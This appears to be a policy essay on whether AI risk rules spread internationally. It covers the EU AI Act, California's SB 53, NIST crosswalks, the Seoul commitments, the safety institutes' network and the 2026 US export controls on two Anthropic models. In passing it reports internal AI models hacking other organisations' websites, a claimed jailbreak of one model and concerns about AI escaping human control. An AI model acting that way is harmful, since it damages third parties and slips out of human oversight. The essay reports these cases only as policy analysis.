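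Drezner also expects agreement to be hardest in old industries, where companies and regulators have invested most in existing rules. Frontier AI is young, so switching to different rules is still fairly cheap, but the cost will rise each year as regulators hire staff and companies build compliance systems around the AI Act or state law. That is a good reason to try to agree on common tests soon.

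Drezner's list of great powers has held up less well. In a reply to the essay, Ann Florini argued that China, India and other emerging economies would have to become decision-makers. Her argument holds for AI, because an agreement between the United States and the European Union would leave out the developers of the strongest open-weight models.

Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, looks at one dominant country, as the United States was in finance. In Simmons's account, this leader is too large to change its own rule when other countries resist, so how much it does to bring them along depends on whether they gain by copying the rule and whether their refusal harms the leader.

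In Simmons's account, a rule spreads mostly through the market when other countries gain by copying it and their refusal would do harm. The leader then supports an international body that offers information and technical help. Minimum capital rules for banks spread this way. If others gain by copying but their refusal does no harm, the leader can leave the rule to spread by itself. If they gain by refusing and their refusal does harm, as with money laundering, the leader has to apply political pressure. It may then also need an international body to watch for offenders, especially if the activity keeps moving from country to country. If they gain by refusing and harm nobody else, Simmons expects no common rule.

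The two questions have different answers for AI tests and for limits on what models may do. A respected test could attract followers, because a Korean developer whose model had passed it could sell more easily to hospitals and banks. A limit could discourage them. Simmons compares such cases to economic sanctions, which raise the profits of anyone who ignores them. If American models had to refuse many questions about computer security, a foreign developer could win customers by answering them, and criminals could use the same model against American companies.

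Simmons's framework therefore predicts that Washington could spread a good test with fairly little effort, but would need pressure and probably a broad international body to spread a limit. Open weights increase the need for such a body, because stopping one publisher would leave others free to release similar models. The administration's opposition to global AI institutions is easier to defend for tests than for limits.

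### The AI Act outside Europe

The AI Act is the best available test of the Brussels effect in AI. Siegmann and Anderljung forecast the Act's influence abroad in August 2022, when it was only a proposal and ChatGPT did not yet exist. They thought parts of it would probably spread through both companies' products and other countries' laws. They expected companies to sell EU-compliant versions of some high-risk products abroad, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They were more doubtful about credit scoring and government systems, which companies often build for one region.

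Four years later, nobody can say whether they were right about high-risk products, because the postponed duties for most of them have not started. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

The forecast was better on general-purpose models. The original proposal did not class them as high-risk, but Siegmann and Anderljung noted that legislators might add rules for them and that developers might then adjust their models worldwide. Legislators did add a chapter on these models, and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply with it. A company that signs the code must still obey the Act but can prove more easily that it does. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less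 scrutiny and smaller fines.

Most of the leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Kroet (2025) counted 26 early signatories, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 companies that accepted the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) explained that companies that don't sign lose the legal certainty signatories get. Meta still refused, complaining that the code restricted innovation. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the early signatories, and the current list does not include Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

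This is good evidence that a large market can influence foreign developers, since companies based in California accepted detailed European guidance on managing extreme risks. The evidence that the guidance changed what they do outside Europe is weaker. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the code existed. Some of the code's security measures probably protect users everywhere, because a developer cannot easily secure a model in only one region, but the companies might have taken many of the same measures without the code.

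The US government objected to the code from the start. In August 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Later that month, Trump threatened tariffs over digital rules. These events gave reason to suspect that American pressure had led the EU to revise the Act in 2026.

The revision's content suggests a more complicated explanation. The Council, which represents the member governments, gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law delayed the high-risk duties, which many European companies also disliked. It did not delay the powers that matter most to American frontier developers, which are the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Those began on 2 August 2026, according to Mills (2026),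 in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* points out that the revision also widened the restrictions on harmful uses, including sexual deepfakes made without consent.

American pressure may have made delaying the EU's AI Act more attractive, but complaints inside Europe seem to have mattered at least as much. Bradford predicted in 2014 that the main check on the EU's regulatory power would come from within the EU. The revision may not have resolved those complaints. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and describes the changes as largely cosmetic, a way for the EU to gain time.

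Several governments have adopted laws that resemble the Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems and on models above a computing threshold, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a large developer. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with similar risk categories in December 2024. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI the same year and postponed it before it took effect.

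Other governments have chosen differently. Canada's bill on high-impact systems died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Japan passed a law that year to promote AI, with no penalties for companies. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the Act, but warned that China's existing AI rules left less room for copying. China has instead continued to write separate rules for particular services.

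The European Commission's *AI Act* page still describes the law as positioning Europe to lead globally. So far the Act's categories have spread further than its penalties. But similar categories in other countries' laws are uncertain evidence of the Act's influence, because legislators with the same worries can arrive at them independently. Other countries may also be waiting to see how the high-risk rules work in Europe before copying them.

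### California's law outside California

The "California effect" is an older version of the same effect. Carmakers that wanted to sell in California had to meet its strict pollution rules, and they often found it cheaper to build all their cars to the same standard. SB 53 has a further source of power because California hosts many of the developers as well as being a large market.

SB 53 has most clearly influenced other American states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and both laws use the same revenue threshold to define a large developer. Illinois followed with a broadly similar law in July 2026. No foreign government appears to have copied SB 53 so far.

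The California law's effect on companies' conduct abroad is harder to find. When a developer publishes a safety framework for California, a regulator in Nairobi can read it too. A company is also unlikely to keep a separate safety team for Californian users, so in both respects the law is difficult to confine to one state.

However, most of the large developers had published such frameworks before SB 53 took effect. The law made this voluntary practice mandatory, so it is harder for a company to abandon it when a rival gets ahead. That could be the law's main benefit to people outside California, but the evidence would be a company keeping its framework under competitive pressure, and the law has been in force for less than a year. SB 53 also lets each company decide most of what its framework contains. A foreign government can read and compare the frameworks, but they do not give it a common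 test result that it could accept instead of running its own tests.

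## What shared AI risk rules have produced so far

The AI Act and SB 53 were each written by one legislature, and others may follow them. Since 2023, governments and companies have also tried to write or use AI risk rules together, and have mostly produced shared terms. Several governments have tested models jointly, but none has agreed to accept another's result on a frontier model in place of its own. The closest things to shared limits are voluntary promises, and those who made them judge their own compliance.

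| Attempt | Date | Participants | What they shared | What they then did | Degree reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's risk framework and its mappings | 2023 to 2025 | US, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, ISO experts | A comparison of terms and procedures | Each country kept its own text | Shared terms |
| Hiroshima AI Process | 2023; updated May 2026 | G7 governments and volunteer companies | A code of conduct and a questionnaire | About 20 organisations reported in the first round | Shared terms |
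| International AI Safety Report | January 2025 and February 2026 | Over 100 experts; advisers from over 30 countries and bodies | Evidence and risk categories | California drew on it for SB 53 | Shared terms |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Since November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Testing methods | Ran joint trial tests | Shared terms, with trials of shared tests |
| First European standard for the AI Act | 2026 | European standards bodies | A technical specification | Most of the duties it supports start in December 2027 | Shared terms so far |
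| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | A promise to set limits on risk | 12 had published frameworks by March 2025 | Shared terms; each company sets its own limits |
| Shenzhen understanding | November 2026 | US and China | The principle of human control over military AI | Neither has explained how it will work | Shared terms |
| Manchester Compact | Planned for November 2027 | Britain, then the G20 | Nothing yet | Britain is preparing technical proposals | None yet |

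### NIST's framework and its foreign counterparts

In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It has four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that follows it would put someone in charge of its diagnostic software, work out which patients the software could harm, measure how often it makes mistakes, and decide what to do about them.

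NIST also publishes mappings, or "crosswalks", that match parts of its framework to parts of other documents. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists mappings to guidance from Japan, Singapore and South Korea and to several ISO standards. Foreign bodies, including Japan's AI safety institute, supplied some of them, and Microsoft supplied one to ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The mappings save companies work. For example, the 2023 mapping to Singapore's testing framework shows users how adopting one framework can help them meet the criteria of the other, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*. Singapore added a second mapping, for generative AI, in May 2025 (NIST (2025)).

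NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, from September 2024, shows most clearly how similar two countries' guidance can be. It compares the American framework with Japan's AI guidelines for business on 39 topics and records "No differences noted" for 33 of them. The other six differ mainly in emphasis. For example, on retiring an AI system, NIST stresses shutting it down safely, while the Japanese guidelines focus on what to disclose to the people affected afterwards.

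That count may overstate how similar the two texts are. NIST says the phrase rules out only major conceptual differences. The topics also come from NIST's own playbook, so a Japanese idea with no American counterpart would not appear in the table. For risk tolerance (how much risk an organisation will accept), the mapping compares seven parts of NIST's framework with a single passage in a Japanese appendix and still lists no difference.

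A close match also does not show that one side copied the other. In a mapping that NIST lists but did not write, the American standards group INCITS states that experts developed two other ISO standards and NIST's framework independently, with some shared foundations in an earlier ISO standard on AI terms. The mappings are therefore weak evidence that American guidance changed anyone else's, though they are good evidence that a company can satisfy several authorities with much the same paperwork.

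The United States can also change its own text in a mapping without the other country's agreement. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. The Japanese mapping currently shows no difference between the two countries' texts on environmental impact. If NIST deleted that subject, the texts would differ even if Japan changed nothing.

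### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, on matters such as risk management, security and information-sharing. Under the reporting framework that followed, organisations answer a long questionnaire about how they carry out those actions. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the system and published reports from about 20 organisations in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

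Nobody evaluates the answers to the Hiroshima process questionnaire. In *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025) point out that an organisation can give false information or describe poor safeguards and still receive recognition under the Hiroshima brand. They add that the process has no specific mechanism for aligning national policies, beyond an attempt to make the questionnaire compatible with other reporting requirements. They wanted governments to require the reports, by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding, and a council of outside experts to assess them.

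The G7 updated the framework in May 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, the new version uses additional sources of data, and its supporters also want companies to adopt the OECD's existing categories for AI incidents. Shared categories would help regulators, who cannot compare two companies' accident records if one counts blocked break-ins and the other counts only successful ones. But when the G7 leaders met at Évian a month later, they did not mention the Hiroshima process in any of their texts. Companies can keep reporting without the leaders' attention, but it is less clear who would make the reports compulsory.

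### The International AI Safety Report and China's categories

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the second edition of a scientific review that governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. More than 100 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report makes no policy recommendations. It divides risks into misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks, such as large job losses.

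Participants in the July forum that Tanner and colleagues describe noted that the incident-reporting provisions in California's SB 53 draw on the international report and on a report the state had commissioned.

The same forum's remark that the three categories appear in Chinese AI law is harder to confirm. China's most detailed official classification of AI risks uses different categories. It appears in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, a standards committee under the country's internet regulator. The framework covers inherent risks, which come from the technology, such as its algorithms and training data; application risks, which come from its use; and secondary risks, which come from its wider consequences.

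The two schemes partly overlap. Using a model to break into a bank would count as misuse in the international report and probably as an application risk in China. But the Chinese scheme classifies risks by where they arise, while the international one classifies them by how harm comes about. China's basic division is older than the first full international report, which came out in January 2025. TC260 published version 1.0 in September 2024, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a Chinese classification that already separated inherent risks from application risks. An interim international report had come out in May 2024, so Chinese experts could have read its categories before choosing different ones.

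The framework isn't law either. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare version 2.0 to NIST's voluntary framework, but they expect China to turn its text into technical standards and regulation much faster. They think its purpose is mainly domestic, partly because the committee released it during China's national cybersecurity week. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of that year's cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

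The subjects covered have become more similar, although they are still categorized differently. Version 2.0 of China's framework went further than version 1.0 on weapons and loss of control. In the preface to version 3.0, the committee writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own improvement, and asks whether its development will outrun human foresight and control. The international report may have contributed to this shift, but China's work has also influenced the report. The 2026 edition highlighted version 2.0 and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies, according to China Daily.

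Two other Chinese cases have clearer foreign origins. The Carnegie Endowment traces the China AI Safety and Development Association to a group of internationally connected experts, who developed it after the Bletchley summit and the creation of the first American and British safety institutes. They wanted a Chinese body that could join global discussions of frontier risks. In a January 2026 report for Chinese industry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology cites NIST's framework and ISO 42001 on managing risk, and uses OpenAI's risk levels as an example for developers. This official publication presents American methods to Chinese companies, though they have no duty to use them.

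### Joint tests without a common result

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes after the Bletchley summit. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the United States announced plans for an international network of these institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as members.

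China was not a member. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes the trade-off in limiting membership. A group of like-minded countries can respond quickly and has plenty of expertise, but other countries may not see its standards as legitimate. A group open to everyone has more legitimacy but works slowly. ISO, for example, typically revises its standards only every five years, by which time a test for a frontier model would be useless.

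The network has moved quickly to run joint trials. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it invented facts when answering questions about a text. They found that small differences in method could change the scores. A second trial, in ten languages including Kiswahili and Telugu, showed that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. By July 2025 members had run a third, on AI agents, which covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. The network was therefore already testing for more than the catastrophic risks on Amodei's list, including fraud, the danger that Thailand's prime minister later raised in Shanghai.

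These exercises tried out testing methods. They set no pass mark, and no government used them to decide whether a company could release a model. The American and British institutes came closer to a shared test in late 2024, when they jointly examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published joint findings. But both institutes did the testing, whereas under mutual recognition one could have accepted the other's results.

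All three names have since changed. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, and the American one became CAISI that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names reflect governments' declining interest in the label "safety", but the change may do little harm to common tests. The network still works on getting countries to measure the same thing in the same way, which they must do before they can accept each other's results.

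Europe is closer to shared tests, but for a different class of product, high-risk AI systems. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for ten standards for these systems to support the AI Act, and their joint committee approved the first in 2026. Once the Act's duties apply, a company that demonstrates compliance in one member country can sell its system in all 27. No company has yet had to rely on the new standard for this, because most of the duties have not started. Governments will not be able to use the standard to determine whether a frontier model can help someone make a pathogen.

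### Limits that companies set for themselves

At the Seoul summit, which South Korea and Britain co-hosted, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology counted 20 signatories by September 2025. They included American, European, Korean, Emirati and Chinese companies, a wider group than the signatories of the EU's code of practice.

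Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. Each company chooses its own level and decides whether a model has reached it. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise even if one stopped at a model that gives a biology student useful help with a weapon and the other stopped at a model that could guide someone with no training.

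Many signatories published their frameworks late or not at all. METR, an American nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline, and xAI's was only a draft. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called global compliance "patchy" and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

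Signatories had also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise, while Google said it was honouring its commitments. The commitments do not name anyone to settle such disputes.

Chinese companies made a separate set of commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024. By January 2026, 22 had signed and 18 had disclosed how they were carrying out the commitments. AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek was missing from a later round. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework and test results that built on international practice. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites these tests as evidence that technical methods may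 be converging while regulation is not. It adds that Chinese developers acknowledge Western tests for dangerous capabilities but have not adopted them systematically.

### The United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They had not held a second round by the end of 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did agree in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI safety then largely disappeared from the two governments' agenda until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. The model's hacking capabilities put the subject "suddenly back on the bilateral agenda", according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*.

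Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May, and the two governments launched a new AI dialogue, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Fudan University (2026) judged that the visit had helped bring AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for talks.

The United States and China wanted different things. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's agenda included guardrails to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Washington also suggested that American and Chinese labs "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In a post that many observers took as a statement of Beijing's terms, China's state broadcaster asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and technological competition. It also asked for third-party audits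 and insisted that the United States first prove that any rules would be equally effective against American companies.

The Center for American Progress argues that the United States already meets much of the demand for equal treatment, though the demand sounds like a way to avoid agreement. Washington had restricted American releases while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its own voluntary framework, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. China had also raised the possibility of joint testing of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Joint testing by the two largest producers of frontier AI would be a bigger step than anything in the network of institutes.

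In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work. Compliance would be difficult to check, because an observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer considered the target or just followed a computer's recommendation. The understanding applies only to armed forces, so it would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

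It extends the principle that Biden and Xi accepted for nuclear weapons to a wider range of military decisions. It also shows that an administration opposed to global AI governance will still endorse a principle jointly with Beijing when both governments fear the same thing. Neither government had to accept the other's standards, laboratories or inspectors.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring both countries into a broader agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the prime minister hoped to act as an "honest broker", relying on Britain's relations with Washington, Beijing and Brussels and the expertise of its AI Security Institute. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee about plans for a Manchester Compact, which G20 members would agree at their November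 2027 summit.

The compact calls for effective human oversight, more transparency and incident reporting from developers, independent evaluation of risks, and the use of AI for beneficial purposes. The AI Security Institute will publish technical proposals before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and Britain has offered other countries its expertise, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

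Agreement on aims looks possible. Trump and Xi have endorsed human control in one field, and six American companies have promised the White House they will hire external auditors. A binding agreement looks unlikely. Krasodomski considers American support essential for one, but the September G20 text stressed national sovereignty and the use of existing rules, and Trump has called warnings of existential risk from AI a "HOAX".

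Britain has also weakened its position by putting the compact before domestic legislation. Other countries can copy the EU's or California's laws, but Britain has no dedicated AI statute for them to copy. It does have one of the most experienced testing institutes in the world. Perhaps the best realistic outcome is that the whole G20 signs a general text, while a smaller group of countries agrees to use British test methods and eventually to accept each other's results. Even that may come late, since Burnham acknowledged that governments might need to start introducing safeguards before the 2027 summit.

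### Why similar rules do not prove that sharing worked

American, European and Chinese texts on AI risk have become more alike since 2023, but attempts to share rules are only one possible reason.

Companies are another reason these rules look alike. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code of practice, answered the Hiroshima questionnaire and joined the White House accord. A company with one safety team will describe the same tests to everyone who asks. Legislators have also built on these descriptions. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* traces the safety frameworks now in Western regulation back to Western industry practice. The EU's code and California's law can look alike because both draw on what the same few companies were already doing.

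Rules can also end up alike because officials read the same sources. If officials in Sacramento and Beijing both read the International AI Safety Report, both may address biological weapons in their rules without ever looking at each other's. The shared evidence is valuable, but the similarity doesn't show whether either government would accept a rule from the other.

Incidents can also prompt several governments to act at once. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' websites. Two months later the Chinese standards body TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, which warned of automated cyberattacks and of AI escaping human control. The disclosures may have influenced the wording, but The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that Chinese policymakers had already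 been preparing for some of the risks that worried Anthropic's researchers. Version 2.0 had covered loss of control a year earlier.

The Seoul commitments are the best evidence that sharing rules caused a change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI did not, and all six published one in the first half of February 2025, around the Paris summit deadline. No new law required this, and no incident explains why six companies in three countries published within the same two weeks. The commitments almost certainly affected when they published, and probably whether some of them published at all. They may have affected the companies' conduct much less, since a company could meet the deadline by writing down what it already did.

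For the other attempts, the best evidence that one set of rules borrowed from another would be an explicit reference. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, named NIST's framework and ISO 42001 as ways for a company to defend itself. No foreign statute among the rules discussed here gives NIST's framework that role. Without a reference, the strongest evidence would be a shared detail that two groups of drafters would be unlikely to choose independently, such as a Chinese standard using the international report's three categories with its definitions. Another warning about biological weapons would not be persuasive, because drafters could have written it independently.

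Revisions to NIST's framework would provide a further test of whether other countries follow it. If NIST removes a subject and Japan and Singapore soon remove it too, they are following the American text. If they keep it, the earlier match probably reflected what they already believed. Researchers could also compare members of the testing network with similar countries outside it, to see whether only the members' regulators began to ask for tests in local languages after the joint trials.

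Shared tests could provide much more direct evidence. For example, Singapore's institute might cancel a planned test of a new model's hacking skills because it had received Britain's results and trusted them. Both countries might care about hacking because they had read the same research or seen a recent accident, but that would not explain why Singapore cancelled its test.

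## Whether other countries can rely on rules made in Washington

If Singapore cancels its own test because it trusts Britain's, it saves money, but its testers lose practice. A government that builds its AI rules around a test made in Washington takes a similar risk on a larger scale. It will take that risk more readily if it expects the American rules to last, US officials to apply them evenly, and models that pass to stay available. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's export controls on two Anthropic models gave other governments reason to worry about all three.

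### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreigner, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working.

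According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that officials had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that American and British officials had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. A foreign regulator who relied on those reviews would have found that they did not guarantee a model would stay available.

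The legal reasoning was new too. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that remote use of software was not an export if the customer did not receive the code or technology. Now it treated remote use of a model by foreigners of any nationality as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this worldwide reach as unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

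On 26 June Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. That day OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls, and none of the reported conditions guaranteed foreign customers any warning.

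### What foreign users lost and how their governments responded

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The ban also covered people defending computer networks in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The practical harm was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been public for only a few days, so few customers could have built much on it. Governments worried more about the precedent. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europeans had always known about their dependence "but never really felt" it.

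Being an ally made no difference. The British government, then led by Keir Starmer, spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The European Union also had to negotiate with the White House, even though the product it wanted to use belonged to a private company.

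Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "It is never a good idea to have one option," according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). CNBC's sources said that at Évian he supported a US-led coalition. The two positions are compatible, since a country can accept American leadership and still want a second supplier. At the G7 summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that France would not buy models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch", according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

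It is harder to show that the ban made governments build alternatives. The European Commission published its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter. The package aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years and attract about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission has not decided how to finance it. The French developer Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion soon after the shutdown, but rounds that large usually take more than a few days to arrange, so the talks probably began before it. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, counts 46 countries with public money in some 135 sovereign AI projects, and many of these must have started before the ban too. The ban gave supporters a better argument for plans they already had.

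Speakers at the July forum that Tanner and colleagues describe said that several firms were turning to Chinese models, or combining them with American ones, where American models were less accessible or affordable. Many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to US frontier models.

Yet the same governments kept moving closer to Washington. Ten new partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined Pax Silica at its June summit, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Kerry argues that the embargo undermined the administration's plan to export American AI. The new memberships suggest that it damaged trust more than it discouraged countries from joining.

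### Changes of direction since 2025

The US government had already changed its AI policy several times. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A country that copied the reporting requirement would have matched American policy for less than 15 months.

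When the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI that June, it kept the job of evaluating models and took on a second job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. This second job will make it harder for CAISI to persuade a regulator in Brussels that its results are neutral.

CAISI's position then changed twice within about five weeks. In early May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from three more developers, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. In June Trump's executive order gave CAISI's parent, NIST, only a consultative role. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, also told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it evaluated, according to Miller's *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security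 Concerns* (2026). Other countries can hardly rely on CAISI's results without access to those reports, though Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, described the halt as a pause while officials carried out the executive order.

Some of these changes brought the administration closer to what its partners wanted. It had opposed almost any AI regulation, but by summer it was reviewing models before release. Rules for a fast-moving technology have to change, and the EU also postponed part of its AI Act. But the EU did that by amending a public law, and companies could follow the drafts for months. The United States has no federal statute that sets duties for frontier developers, so a president or cabinet secretary could make each of the administration's changes with a signature.

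It is just as hard to judge whether officials applied the rules evenly. Fortune (2026) noted that Trump had called Anthropic an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company", and the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that without a formal test or threshold, nobody could tell whether officials feared the model or disliked the company. Officials also approached OpenAI two weeks later, which is evidence against a purely personal motive, though they gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request. A published threshold would have let outsiders check whether officials treated the two companies alike.

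### A framework that other countries cannot read

The administration finished its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models at the end of July but did not publish it. The administration has classified the benchmarks for hacking ability and the threshold that determines which models the framework covers. According to The Next Web, an official said in August that the framework itself was unclassified, but added that "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

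Protect Democracy Project, an American nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page text called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the legal exemptions the government claimed for that text, including one for classified information. That exemption seems to conflict with what the official said in August.

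Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing a detailed test of hacking skills could help hackers. The Cato Institute (2026) accepts this but sees no reason to hide basic definitions, such as what makes a model "covered". A columnist at Semafor suspects that the government has little to hide because it is still working out how to evaluate these models. If so, the secrecy may be harmless for now, but other countries also don't yet have much of an American standard to adopt.

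Nobody outside the process knows whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* identifies this gap, which may be the most important one for those governments. Shared testing depends on both sides having the model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, the Financial Times reported. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. No public evidence connects Anthropic's decision to the framework, but Britain cannot rule out a connection while the text is secret.

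### What the shutdown showed about American power

The June episode was also encouraging for anyone who wants enforceable limits on AI. Lutnick's letter arrived on a Friday afternoon, and by that night Anthropic was removing two of the world's strongest models from every country. No other government has shown it can do this. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks but kept it running elsewhere.

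Most shared AI rules so far have had no one able to enforce them. If a model helped amateurs make a pathogen, other governments would want someone to be able to stop it everywhere immediately, and Washington has now proved that it can. CEPA suggests that voluntary frameworks may need coercive tools behind them. Even Anthropic, which objected to the order, said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

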